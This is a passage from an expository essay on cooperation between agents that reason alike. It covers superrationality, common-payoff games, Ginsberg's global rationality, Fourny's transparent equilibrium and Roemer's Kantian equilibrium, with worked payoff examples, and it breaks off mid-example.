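If a dilemma has T = 10, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, then f(p) = 1 + 8p − 6p², which is highest at p = 2/3. Each player then expects about 3.67, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so under common behaviour, always cooperating is irrational in this game. The lone defector's payoff is so large that the players do better by occasionally exploiting each other, even though they sometimes both defect.

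Always cooperating is the best common mixture exactly when R ≥ (T+S)/2. If this condition holds, the middle term of f(p) is at most 2p(1−p)R. Since P is less than R, the sum is less than R for any p below 1. If the condition fails, f slopes downwards at p = 1, so a small probability of defection raises both players' expected payoffs. The payoffs used earlier, 5, 3, 1 and 0, meet the condition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a dilemma "pure" if no such mixture can improve on mutual cooperation for both players. Simple exchanges always meet this condition. Suppose Bill and Rose each own a cap they value at 1, and each values the other's cap at k, where k is greater than 1. A player who gets the other's cap and keeps their own has 1+k, and a player who gives their cap away for nothing has 0. The average of these is (1+k)/2, which is less than the k each gets from a fair exchange,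 so Bill and Rose have no reason to randomise.

In the impure dilemma, a device that picks one player to defect and the other to cooperate, with equal chances, would give each an average payoff of 5. Private randomising recovers only part of this gain, because the players cannot coordinate who defects. Their mixture, in which each cooperates with probability 2/3, is also not a Nash equilibrium. If Column plays it, Row expects 2 by cooperating and 7 by defecting, so Row would defect with certainty if the players acted independently. To sustain the mixture, the link between the players' procedures has to hold for changes in their probabilities as well as their moves.

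The best common mixture can therefore differ from the equilibrium that game theorists would choose for its symmetry. Tewolde and colleagues discuss a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, each gets −10. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and expects −0.1. Under common behaviour, both swerve with the same probability p and each expects −10(1−p)², so both should always swerve and get 0. This is not an equilibrium, because either driver could gain by going straight alone.

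Symmetry protects the drivers in this game. In each of the two asymmetric equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. If each driver aims for the equilibrium they prefer, both go straight and get −10. A player who wants to break a game's symmetry needs to be sure that the other player will aim for the same equilibrium.

### The Platonia dilemma

Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, describes a larger game in which symmetry is a problem. A trillionaire named S.N. Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, offering a billion-dollar prize. Each may send a telegram containing only their name, at no cost, but they may not consult one another. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins the billion. If none or more than one arrives, nobody gets anything.

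If all twenty people follow the same procedure and it does not randomise, either all of them send a telegram or none do, and nobody wins. If exactly one person sent a telegram, that person would be better off and the others no worse off, but no such procedure can produce this outcome.

Suppose instead that each of n players sends a telegram with probability p. The probability that exactly one does so is

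np(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 1/n, so twenty players should each throw a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number comes up. The probability that somebody wins is then (1−1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1/2 for two players and about 0.377 for twenty. As n grows, it approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, where e is now the base of natural logarithms. With twenty players, the prize goes unclaimed about 36 per cent of the time because nobody sends a telegram, and about 26 per cent because several people do.

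Each player's chance of winning is one twentieth of the group's, or a little under 1.9 per cent. No other common procedure gives anyone a better chance. This holds however much the players dislike risk, because each of them gets either the prize or nothing.

Sending a telegram weakly dominates not sending one, since a player who doesn't send one can never win. If Row expects the other nineteen to throw their dice, sending a telegram without throwing raises Row's chance of winning from 1.9 to about 38 per cent. If everyone reasons this way, all twenty send telegrams and nobody wins. In the Platonia dilemma, then, the players need to do different things, as in Ginsberg's game, and each would gain by departing alone from the best common procedure, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

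### When everybody receives the same payoff

The temptation to depart alone disappears if the players always receive equal payoffs. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies games of this type, called common-payoff games. In one example, two self-driving taxis serve two groups of people, one going home and the other going to work. Each taxi gets 2 if they go to different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. This is Ginsberg's game with 1 added to every payoff. The best common mixture is again a fair coin toss, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5.

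If Auto has a permit only for the workplace and Mobile only for the residential area, their positions differ. The payoffs now favour one of the two ways of splitting up, so the taxis can get 2 without tossing coins. The permits limit what each taxi can do, but they solve the problem caused by the taxis being identical.

The coin toss is a Nash equilibrium in the original version because, when Mobile tosses a coin, the expected payoff is 1.5 wherever Auto goes. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that a symmetric mixture in a common-payoff game is a Nash equilibrium if no small change that keeps it symmetric would improve it. They call such a mixture a local symmetric optimum.

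The two-player case shows why. Let both players use a mixture s, and write u(s, s) for their common payoff. Suppose that one of them could raise it by switching alone to another mixture t, so that u(t, s) is greater than u(s, s). Now let both players use t with a small probability q and s otherwise. Their expected payoff is

(1−q)²u(s, s) + 2q(1−q)u(t, s) + q²u(t, t).

If q is small enough, the chance that both use t is negligible compared with the chance that only one does. Since a switch by one player is an improvement, the small joint change is too, so s was not a local symmetric optimum.

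By this argument, a player who assumes the others would change with them (common behaviour) and one who assumes the others would stay as they are (independent behaviour) can both accept the same mixture. The prisoner's dilemma does not have this property, because a switch that benefits the player who makes it harms the other.

The converse is false. In another version of the taxi game, both groups are large and need both taxis, so each taxi gets 1 if they go to the same group and 0 otherwise. If both toss coins, each expects 1/2 and neither can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But both would get 1 under a procedure that always sends them home. Assuming common behaviour therefore rules out the coin tosses, while assuming independent behaviour does not.

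### Stability when several players change

A local symmetric optimum can still be unstable when several players change in different ways. Suppose Auto becomes slightly more likely to drive to the workplace. Mobile then does better by serving the people who want to go home, which gives Auto more reason to drive to the workplace. If Auto raises its probability of going to work from 1/2 to 1/2 + d and Mobile lowers its own to 1/2 − d, they divide the work better and their expected payoff rises to 1.5 + 2d². If both raise it by d, they collide more often and the payoff falls to 1.5 − 2d².

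Emmons and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of common-payoff games, a local symmetric optimum withstands every small joint change, including asymmetric ones, if and only if it involves no randomising. The class excludes degenerate games, roughly those in which randomising makes no difference to the payoff or in which several players are indifferent between moves.

To see how often this matters, they generated a hundred games for every combination of two to five players and two to five moves each. They searched for the best symmetric mixture in each game, using twenty runs of two optimisation methods. When the payoffs were entirely random, the best mixture they found was unstable in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the numbers of players and moves. In games built to give the highest payoffs when players chose the same move, it was always stable. These games were artificial,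 and how the results apply to real tasks depends on whether those tasks reward doing the same thing or dividing up the work.

Breaking the symmetry isn't always worth attempting. In another of their examples, ten robots each choose among three moves. If all play a, the team gets 1. If exactly one plays b and the other nine play c, the team gets slightly more than 1. Any other combination gives the team 0. The second plan is a Platonia dilemma with a shared prize. If each robot plays b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, exactly one plays b about 39 per cent of the time. The robots should therefore all play a unless success under the second plan is worth more than about 2.6. Playing a also involves no randomising, so small changes by several robots at once don't improve the team's payoff.

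Players may also share only part of their situation. *Symmetry, Equilibria, and Robustness in Common-Payoff Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2021) describes four radio stations at the corners of a square, each broadcasting either weather or music. People in the neighbourhood at each corner can hear their own station and the two next to it. A neighbourhood is worth 0 if it gets no weather report, 1 if it gets only weather and 2 if it gets both, and the stations' common payoff is the total.

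If all four stations have to use the same procedure, they do best when each plays music with probability √2 − 1, or about 0.41, which gives an expected total of about 6.6. If only opposite stations have to do the same thing, one pair can broadcast the weather and the other pair music. Every neighbourhood then hears both, and the total is 8. This only requires that the stations can tell one pair from the other, not that all four have different roles.

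### Finding the symmetries of a game

Someone has to find a game's symmetries before players can use or break them. They are easy to check by eye in a small payoff table but can be hard to see in a larger game. Tewolde and colleagues found that how hard they are to find depends on whether the moves have shared names. If they do, a computer can find all the player-swapping symmetries in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the payoff table.

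If the search must also consider renaming the moves, deciding whether a game has any symmetry is as hard as the graph automorphism problem, which asks whether the points of a network can be rearranged so that all its connections stay the same. Nobody knew a polynomial-time method for that problem when this result was published. The difficulty arises even with two players, but it disappears if the number of moves per player is limited.

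Nash proved in 1951 that every game has at least one Nash equilibrium that respects all its symmetries, treating symmetric players and symmetric moves alike. Finding one can be harder than finding an arbitrary equilibrium. In a common-payoff game without restrictions, a computer can read through the payoff table and pick the joint move with the highest payoff. If the players have to act symmetrically, they may be unable to play that joint move, and the computer has to search among mixtures of moves instead. Tewolde and colleagues showed that this search is, in general, as hard as the problems solved by gradient descent, an algorithm that improves a solution in repeated small steps.

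The same result applies to several agents running the same software and to a single agent who faces a decision more than once but cannot remember the earlier occasions. The forgetful agent cannot plan to act differently the second time, because both occasions look the same. In Ginsberg's game, a forgetful person who has to choose *a* once and *b* once is in the same position as two copies of a program, and can do no better than toss a coin each time.

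## What should players who reason alike do when their positions differ?

When players hold different positions, the cooperation theorem can leave several joint moves open. This happened with the costly hallway light and the lopsided prisoner's dilemma, because the test of irrationality provided no way to weigh a gain in one position against a loss in the other.

Ginsberg's 1985 report supplies the weights. An agent judges a procedure by its expected payoff over all the games it may meet, including those in which it holds the other player's position. Ginsberg called this global rationality. Let p(g) be the probability that agent i expects to meet game g, where each permuted version of a game counts separately. As before, pay(i, D, g) is what i receives when everybody uses procedure D. A procedure is globally rational if no other procedure gives a higher value of

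Σ p(g) × pay(i, D, g),

where the sum runs over all games. A large gain in one game can now outweigh a small loss in another.

If an agent is equally likely to hold either position in a two-player game, its expected payoff from a joint move is half the sum of the two players' payoffs. A procedure can choose separately in each game, so the best procedure always selects the attainable joint move with the highest total payoff. Global rationality therefore requires players to leave the costly light on, whereas the earlier test only permitted this. In the dilemma where mutual cooperation gives Row 3 and Column 4, the total is 7, compared with 5 for exploitation, so both players cooperate.

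### Two processors and one accelerator

In Ginsberg's example, two processors each have a job to finish, and either may request the one available accelerator. The first processor's job takes 6 units of time without the accelerator and 2 with it. The second processor's job takes 4 units without it and 1 with it. If both request the accelerator, the system refuses both. Call these the long job and the short job. The table gives the time for the long job and then for the short job, so lower numbers are better:

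| | Short job: request | Short job: no request |
|---|---|---|
| **Long job: request** | 6, 4 | 2, 4 |
| **Long job: no request** | 6, 1 | 6, 4 |

A request never slows a processor down, and it speeds the processor up if the other makes none. Two independent processors that reason this way both make a request, and they take 10 units in total. The cooperation theorem excludes this outcome, because if only one made a request, it would finish sooner and the other would be no worse off. But the theorem doesn't determine which one should make the request.

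The total time is 2 + 4 = 6 if the long job gets the accelerator and 6 + 1 = 7 if the short job gets it. A processor that is equally likely to have either job therefore averages 3 units under a procedure that favours the long job and 3.5 under one that favours the short job. Under global rationality, the processor with the long job makes the request and the other does not. They need no messages if each knows the times for both jobs.

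The answer changes if the long job loses less time by waiting. Suppose that when the short job has the accelerator, the long job takes 3 units instead of 6, as it would if it could take over the accelerator after 1 unit and then needed 2 units of its own. Giving the short job priority now takes 3 + 1 = 4 units in total, compared with 6 for the other arrangement, so the processor with the long job should hold back. Its job finishes 1 unit later than if it had gone first, but the short job finishes 3 units sooner.

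The accelerator still saves 4 units on the long job and only 3 on the short one, compared with never using it. An agent that compared only these savings would wrongly give priority to the long job. Even if the short job could also wait its turn and finish in 3 units instead of 4, the total with the long job first would be 5, which is still more than 4.

### Three results about global rationality

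Ginsberg's Theorem 6.1 shows that, in a single game where the positions are equally likely and exactly one joint move has the highest total payoff, a globally rational procedure returns each player's part of that move. A tie can leave the players without a common plan. If the short job took 5 units without the accelerator, both arrangements would total 7, and two processors that broke the tie differently might both ask for the accelerator or both hold back.

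By Theorem 6.2, agents can come to share a procedure without copying it from each other. Globally rational agents with the same expectations face the same maximisation problem. If it has only one solution, they all arrive at it, so a designer does not have to give them identical programs. However, the calculation assumes common behaviour. An agent that treated the others' procedures as fixed would still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, no matter how often it expected to swap positions with them.

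Theorem 6.3 shows that no other set of procedures Pareto-dominates the shared procedure, even if every agent in the set uses a different one. The shared procedure produces the highest possible total payoff in every game, so it also produces the highest possible sum of the agents' expected payoffs. A set that helped one agent and hurt nobody would have to raise that sum, which is impossible.

This argument works only if a shared procedure can reach the best total. It fails in the corridor game, which is not locally disambiguated, because two different programs can do better there than two copies of one program.

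### Testing the assumptions

Agents with different expectations can fail badly even if both are globally rational. Suppose an agent expects to have the long job with probability q. In the original example, its expected time is 4 − 2q if the long job has priority and 1 + 5q if the short job does. It prefers to give the long job priority when q is more than 3/7.

Now suppose one agent expects to have the long job 60 per cent of the time and the other expects to have it 40 per cent of the time. Both can be right, since one has the long job whenever the other has the short one. But the first agent favours giving the accelerator to the long job, and the second favours giving it to the short job. They never use the accelerator, because both ask for it when the first agent has the long job and neither asks when the first agent has the short job.

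Theorem 6.3 also requires the agents to agree on how often each game will occur. Suppose that jobs arrive in the morning and the evening, and that each agent is equally likely to get either job. One agent expects nine tenths of the work to arrive in the morning, while the other expects nine tenths in the evening. If each has the accelerator in the period it expects to be busy, an agent averages 1.5 units when it has the accelerator (the mean of 2 and 1) and 5 when it does not (the mean of 6 and 4). Each expects an average of 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.85 units, which is better than the 3 it expects from the shared procedure. Both would therefore prefer to use different procedures, even though at least one of them is wrong about when the work will arrive.

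Adding payoffs also assumes that they are comparable, which Pareto dominance does not require. Doubling all of Column's payoffs leaves the same joint moves dominated but can change which total is highest. If each unit of delay to the short job counts twice as much, favouring the long job gives a weighted delay of 2 + 8 = 10 and favouring the short job gives 6 + 2 = 8, so the short job should have priority. A company that owns both processors can decide how much each unit of delay matters. When rival designers build agents with different aims, the game does not specify how to weigh one agent's payoffs against another's.

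Maximizing the total can also harm one player. In the lopsided dilemma, suppose that Row gets 10 instead of 5 for defecting alone. The payoffs then total 10 if Row defects and Column cooperates, compared with 7 if both cooperate. Global rationality therefore requires Row to defect and Column to cooperate, although Column gets 0 and would have got 1 if both had defected. An agent that holds each position half the time can accept this, since it averages 5 instead of the 3.5 it would get from mutual cooperation. An agent that is always in Column's position can accept the procedure only if it counts payoffs in a position it will never hold.

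The economist John Harsanyi had used the same arithmetic in moral philosophy in the 1950s. He imagined an impartial observer who judges a society as if they had an equal chance of being any of its members, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. Such an observer prefers the society with the highest average utility. The equal chance is imaginary, and one assumes it to be impartial. Ginsberg's agent needs no moral motive to give both positions equal weight if it really expects to change places. But if its position is permanent, only something like Harsanyi's impartiality would lead it to do so.

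### Perfect prediction in asymmetric games

Fourny extends superrational reasoning to asymmetric games without adding payoffs together. The players in this approach are rational and correctly predict one another's moves, and both of these things would still be true if any of them had moved differently. Fourny calls the resulting solution the perfectly transparent equilibrium. One finds it by elimination:

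1. For each of a player's moves, find that player's worst payoff among the remaining joint moves. The highest of these worst payoffs is the player's guarantee.
2. Eliminate every joint move that gives any player less than their guarantee.
3. Repeat both steps with what remains, ignoring moves that no longer belong to any remaining joint move. Stop when one joint move or none is left.

Here is one of Fourny's examples, with new names for the moves:

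| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Row's worst payoffs are 1 from top, 0 from middle and 5 from bottom, so Row's guarantee is 5. Column's worst payoffs are 0, 2 and 3, so Column's guarantee is 3. Only three joint moves meet both guarantees: top and left (6, 8), bottom and centre (8, 5), and bottom and right (5, 6).

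In the next round, top can lead only to 6 for Row, while bottom can still lead to 5, so Row's guarantee rises to 6. Left can lead only to 8 for Column, so Column's guarantee rises to 8. Top and left is the only joint move that meets both guarantees, so it is the equilibrium.

Independent players would get 5 and 6 instead of 6 and 8, because bottom strictly dominates Row's other moves and Column's best response to it is right. Players would do worse still under informed rationality, where each expects the other to respond in their own interest. Row would play top, expecting left in response, and Column would play right, expecting bottom, so both would get 4. Global rationality gives the same outcome as Fourny's solution here, since top and left has the highest total, 14.

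The most contentious step is in the second round, where Row concludes that top would lead to 6. Column could also respond to top with centre or right, giving Row 1 or 4. Fourny excludes these outcomes by assuming that Row would have been rational even after choosing top, since a rational Row would not accept 1 or 4 when bottom guarantees 5. Row therefore infers Column's move from the assumption that Row's own choice is rational. The translucent players of Halpern and Pass cannot reason this way, because they assume only that the others would remain rational after a switch.

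Fourny's method requires games without ties, in which no player is indifferent between two joint moves, and it does not allow randomising. Under these conditions, at most one joint move can survive. While two or more remain, at least one player has a choice of moves, and that player's guarantee is higher than the worst payoff from one of them, so each round eliminates at least one joint move. The survivor is never Pareto-dominated, because any joint move that dominated it would have met the same guarantees and survived too.

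The players do not need a common scale, because only the order of each player's own payoffs matters. Each player also always gets at least what they could have secured alone. In the dilemma where exploitation of Column had the highest total, Fourny's method eliminates exploitation in the first round and then selects mutual cooperation.

But some games have no such equilibrium. In chicken, the first round eliminates the crash. Each driver can then secure their highest payoff by going straight, but no joint move gives both drivers that payoff. Battle of the sexes, where two people want to go out together but prefer different places, has no such equilibrium either. Fourny reports testing about 12 million games with three moves per player, of which about 9 million had such an equilibrium.

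The method does not cover the accelerator example because the example contains ties. Fourny suggests removing ties by adding a little noise to the payoffs, but here the answer depends on which noise is added. If a refusal adds 0.2 to both processors' times and leaving the accelerator idle adds 0.1, no joint move survives. If instead a refusal adds 0.1, an idle accelerator adds 0.2, and a processor loses 0.3 while the other uses the accelerator, the only survivor is both asking, and the jobs take 6.1 and 4.1. Under global rationality, the long job gets the accelerator in both cases, because these small changes barely affect the totals.

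### Changing everyone's contribution in the same proportion

In many cooperation problems, players choose how much to contribute rather than choosing among a few moves. For these games, Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, defines a Kantian equilibrium as a set of contributions in which no player would like everyone to multiply their contribution by the same factor. The name refers to Kant's principle that one should act only on rules that one could will everyone to follow.

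Roemer's later paper *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (2019) uses fishing on a shared lake as its main example. People keep what they catch, but every extra hour of fishing makes everyone's hours less productive. Someone who treats the others' hours as fixed fishes too much, because the extra hours also reduce the others' catch. A Kantian thinking of fishing 5 per cent longer asks whether they would be better off, counting only their own catch and labour, if everyone did the same.

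If all the fishers have the same skills and preferences, each can ask how long they would like everybody to fish, and they will all give the same answer. Fishers who differ will disagree, but there can still be a set of hours, possibly different for each fisher, such that none of them wants to raise or lower everyone's hours by the same proportion.

Roemer's efficiency result covers games in which higher contributions always help the other players and games in which they always harm them. In either case, no other set of contributions Pareto-dominates a Kantian equilibrium in which everyone contributes something. The proof resembles the argument from common behaviour because it compares the equilibrium with a change that everybody makes together.

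Suppose that some other set of fishing hours were at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Let Ann be the person whose hours under it are smallest relative to their equilibrium hours, say 80 per cent. If everybody cut their equilibrium hours to 80 per cent, Ann would fish exactly as long as under the supposed improvement, and nobody else would fish longer than under it. If somebody else would fish less, Ann strictly prefers the common cut to the equilibrium, which contradicts the definition of the equilibrium. If nobody would, the common cut is the same as the supposed improvement, so whoever benefits from the improvement prefers the common cut to the equilibrium, which also contradicts the definition.

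In the fishing example, even redistributing the catch could not make everybody better off than they are in the equilibrium. The condition that everyone contributes matters because everyone contributing nothing is also a Kantian equilibrium. Multiplying zero contributions changes nothing.

People in symmetric situations often ask what they would like everyone to do, but Roemer calls the proportional question "not natural" and offers it as a recommendation rather than a description of how people think. The approach also presupposes trust. Roemer accepts Nash equilibrium as the rational solution of a one-shot game, whereas the Stanford group meant its argument to apply to players who meet only once.

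The common change that players should consider also depends on how they share the product. If hunters divide their catch equally, Roemer finds that they should consider changing everyone's work by the same number of hours instead of by the same factor. A hunter who wants a two-hour nap should ask whether they would like everyone to take one.

A more basic difficulty is that "the same proportion" depends on what one measures. The economist Itai Sher objected in 2020 that one can relabel the strategies in a game, leaving all the payoffs unchanged, and get a different Kantian equilibrium. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium*, illustrate this with two countries that reduce pollution. Each country's payoff is the total reduction minus its own spending. A reduction of q costs 0.2(e^q − 1) in country 1 and 0.5(e^q − 1) in country 2, where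 e is the base of natural logarithms. The countries can consider scaling up their reductions or scaling up their spending. Sloev and Lianos calculated the first three rows below, and the last gives the joint move that global rationality would select:

| | Spending, country 1 | Spending, country 2 | Payoff, country 1 | Payoff, country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent choice** | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
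| **Kantian, scaling reductions** | 1.52 | 1.88 | 2.19 | 1.83 |
| **Kantian, scaling spending** | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| **Highest total payoff** | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.89 | 2.19 |

If the countries scale spending, both get the same benefit from a common increase, so they can both be content with the current level only if they also bear the same cost. If they scale reductions, country 2 ends up spending more than country 1, even though it gets less for its money.

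The two measures would have agreed if spending rose with the square of the reduction in both countries, because doubling every reduction would then quadruple all spending. They also agree when identical players make identical contributions, so symmetric examples can hide the problem. According to Sloev and Lianos, Roemer accepted Sher's point but saw the choice of measure as part of the model's moral content. On this view, people who want to cooperate must first work out what "doing the same" means in their situation.

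The reference point for measuring contributions also matters. Sloev and Lianos's *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) considers a Kantian who meets an independent reasoner. For example, suppose each of two players receives the sum of both contributions, and contributing x costs x²/2. Two independent reasoners each contribute 1 and get 1.5, while two Kantians each contribute 2 and get 2. In a mixed pair, a Kantian who scales contributions from zero contributes about 1.62 and gets 1.31, while the independent reasoner gets 2.12.

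The Kantian can avoid this loss by scaling only the part of each contribution above 1. The independent reasoner contributes nothing above 1, so scaling does not change that player's contribution. The Kantian then does best by also contributing 1, and both get 1.5. Two Kantians can still get 2 each.

### Dividing the gains

Minimum contributions can also determine who benefits from cooperation. *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) studies a broad class of games in which contributions always help or always harm the other players. It proves that if players scale only what they give beyond the minimum, every Pareto-efficient joint move in which everyone contributes is a Kantian equilibrium for some choice of minimum contributions. In the pollution example, country 1's minimum could be a reduction of about 0.92 and country 2's could be zero. If both then reduce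 pollution by a further 1.39, they reach the highest total payoff, and neither wants to scale these further reductions up or down.

Under Kantian reasoning, whoever sets the minimums therefore decides how the gains are divided. Sloev and Lianos mention three criteria for choosing: the highest total payoff, the best result for the worst-off player, and Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

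In the pollution example, the worse-off country does best when both spend the same amount, which gives each 2.03. If independent choice is the fallback, the bargaining solution coincides with the highest total, because each country gains 0.39 there. This depends partly on the units, since counting one country's payoffs double would move the highest total but not the bargaining solution. Of the three efficient outcomes in the table, country 1 does best when they scale reductions and country 2 does best with the highest total, so they can disagree about how to cooperate even if both are willing.

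Armstrong (2017) reaches the same problem in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, starting from a theory of how agents should decide when they may have copies. Identical agents that use the same strategy have nothing to negotiate, since neither can expect to gain at the other's expense, but agents that differ may disagree about who should get most of the gains. Armstrong therefore considers the theory incomplete without a "fair", or at least agreed, way to divide the gains, and does not specify one.

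Global rationality includes such a method, but it relies on agents changing positions. In the original accelerator example, cooperating this way lets the long job finish 4 units sooner than if both processors had asked, while the short job takes 4 units either way. Agents that are equally likely to have either job both benefit, because each takes 3 units on average instead of 5, but a processor that always has the short job gains nothing.

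## Is this the same argument as superrationality?

The Stanford report of 1984 cites two informal arguments as analogues of its own. Lawrence Davis published one in 1977 and returned to it in 1985, and Hofstadter published the other in a June 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Both arguments conclude that players who reason alike should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and in symmetric games both recommend the same moves as the common-behaviour assumption. But Davis and Hofstadter infer from the players' rationality that they will choose alike, whereas the Stanford group assumed it. The two approaches therefore give different results when two moves are equally good or when the players' positions differ.

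### Davis's argument from symmetry

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport had suggested the idea in 1966 without pressing it. Davis developed it into a full argument, which Reiner (1995), in *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes as an attempt to show that rationality prescribes cooperation under certain conditions. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, states this kind of argument for two prisoners, Andrea and Bryan. With the payoffs used so far, its steps are:

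1. Andrea and Bryan are both rational, and each knows that the other is.
2. They face the same problem with the same information.
3. Rational people in the same situation choose alike.
4. So either both will cooperate or both will defect.
5. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.
6. Each should therefore cooperate.

A weaker version requires only that the prisoners are likely to choose alike. Let m be the probability that Bryan's choice matches Andrea's, whichever she makes. She expects 3m by cooperating and m + 5(1−m) by defecting, so cooperation is better if m is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In general, m has to exceed

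(T−S) / ((T−S) + (R−P)),

where T, R, P and S are the payoffs for defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and cooperating alone. This threshold is always above one half, because T−S is larger than R−P in every prisoner's dilemma. Collins rejects both versions on the ground that neither prisoner's choice affects the other's.

### Hofstadter's argument from reasoning

Hofstadter also begins with a loose kind of similarity. Suppose two distant counties have voted alike in many elections. Neither influences the other, but similar pressures act on their voters, so a forecaster can use one result to predict the other. Similarly, a person's own choice is some evidence of what similar people will choose. This evidence is only statistical, because people weigh the same considerations differently.

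To get a firmer link, he considers players who rely on reasoning alone. If a schoolgirl in one county and a schoolboy in the other divide 507 by 13, both get 39. He wrote that "if reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer". The argument then runs:

1. A valid argument is valid for everybody, so people who correctly reason their way to an answer all reach the same one.
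2. The players face the same question and use nothing but reasoning to answer it.
3. So either all of them will cooperate or all of them will defect.
4. Each player does better if all cooperate.
5. Cooperation is therefore the answer that reasoning dictates.

He called players who reason this way superrational. The arithmetic example differs from the dilemma in that the children can each work out 39 without considering what the other will write, whereas superrational players use the fact that their answers will match to find the answer. As Fourny describes it, they assume that exactly one move is rational and use this assumption to identify that move. Someone who thinks that defection is rational can accept the first three steps and conclude that everyone will defect. The disagreement is over whether a player may choose between the two uniform outcomes as if they were options. The proof from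 common behaviour makes the same comparison when it switches all the players together.

### Inferring that players are alike

Players can satisfy the common-behaviour assumption by following the same bad procedure, and there need not be a reason why their procedures match. Davis and Hofstadter's argument requires the players to be good reasoners, because only their rationality connects their choices.

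This matters when Row considers what would happen if Row defected. Under common behaviour, Column would defect too, by definition. But if Row knows only that both players are rational, and has concluded that rational players cooperate, then defecting would be a mistake, and Column's rationality gives Row no reason to think that Column would make it too. Row may be entitled to believe that both will do the same thing, but not that Column would have defected if Row had. Critics of symmetry arguments have concentrated on the step from the first belief to the second.

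The two approaches also treat ties differently. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, give this example:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b | Column plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays b** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays c** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Reasoning about the best common move rules out c but does not favour a over b, so two superrational players may choose differently and get 0. If each picks a or b at random, they expect 1.5, less than the 2 they could have had from c. Players with the same procedure break the tie in the same way and get 3, provided that the moves have shared names and the procedure does not randomise. Ginsberg's globally rational agents may also break ties differently, so they are closer to superrational players in this respect.

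### The best outcome on the diagonal

Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, gives superrationality a formal definition. A Hofstadter equilibrium of a symmetric game is a joint move on the diagonal, where everyone does the same thing, that pays at least as much as every other joint move there. Here are three of his examples:

| Game | Payoffs if both do the same | Payoffs if they differ | Hofstadter equilibrium | Nash equilibria |
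|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting | 3 for the defector, 0 for the cooperator | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| **Chicken** | 2 each for swerving, 0 each for going straight | 3 for going straight, 1 for swerving | Both swerve | One swerves, the other goes straight |
| **Choosing a meal** | 2 each for pizza, 1 each for sushi | 0 each | Both choose pizza | Both choose pizza, or both choose sushi |

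In the dilemma and in chicken, either player could gain by departing alone from the Hofstadter equilibrium. In the game where the players choose a meal, neither player could gain this way, and the Hofstadter equilibrium is the better of two Nash equilibria.

In symmetric games, assuming common behaviour gives the same answers as superrationality, because it leaves only the moves with the highest v(m), the payoff each player gets when everybody makes move m.

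Tohmé and Viglizzo prove that every symmetric game with a finite number of moves has at least one such outcome. Players who all make the same move get the same payoff, so they agree on the ranking of the diagonal outcomes, and a finite list has a highest entry. The result also holds if players can randomise. Their common payoff then changes continuously with the mixture they share, and the set of possible mixtures is closed and bounded, so the payoff reaches a maximum.

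The superrational outcome can be better or worse than a Nash equilibrium. It is much better in the traveller's dilemma, where two people each claim a sum between 2 and 100. Both receive the lower claim, but whoever claimed less gets a bonus of 2 and the other loses 2. Superrational players both claim 100. In the Nash equilibrium both claim 2, because at any higher figure someone could gain by claiming slightly less. The superrational outcome is worse in Ginsberg's corridor game when players don't randomise, with a payoff of 0 compared with 1 in the Nash equilibria.

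Fourny's definition uses only the order of each player's payoffs, so it does not distinguish a dilemma where a lone defector gets 5 from one where a lone defector gets 10. This difference matters if players can randomise, because always cooperating may no longer be the best common mixture.

### Choosing one act or a whole procedure

Davis and Hofstadter asked what to do in one game, while the Stanford group judged a procedure by its results across all games. The two methods agree in a symmetric game, because swapping the players leaves the game unchanged. They can disagree when the players' positions differ. In the hallway light example, only the person who leaves has a decision to make, so superrational players have no common choice to reason about, but a shared procedure still applies to both positions.

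One could try to extend superrationality to asymmetric games in which the players have the same moves. Tohmé and Viglizzo call a move superrationally justifiable if, assuming everybody makes the same move, no other move would be better for any player. They give two examples where this works badly. One is a battle of the sexes, in which two people get 2 and 1 if both go to the boxing, 1 and 2 if both go to the ballet, and nothing if they go to different events. Neither move is superrationally justifiable, because the players disagree about which common choice is best.

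The players still disagree if they can randomise. The first does best if both always choose boxing, and the second if both always choose ballet. (The paper's calculation finds the worst common mixture for each player instead of the best, but its conclusion that they disagree is correct.) Common behaviour does not determine where they go either, but it excludes procedures that send them to different places.

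In the other example, a superrationally justifiable move exists but leads to a poor result:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays b** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

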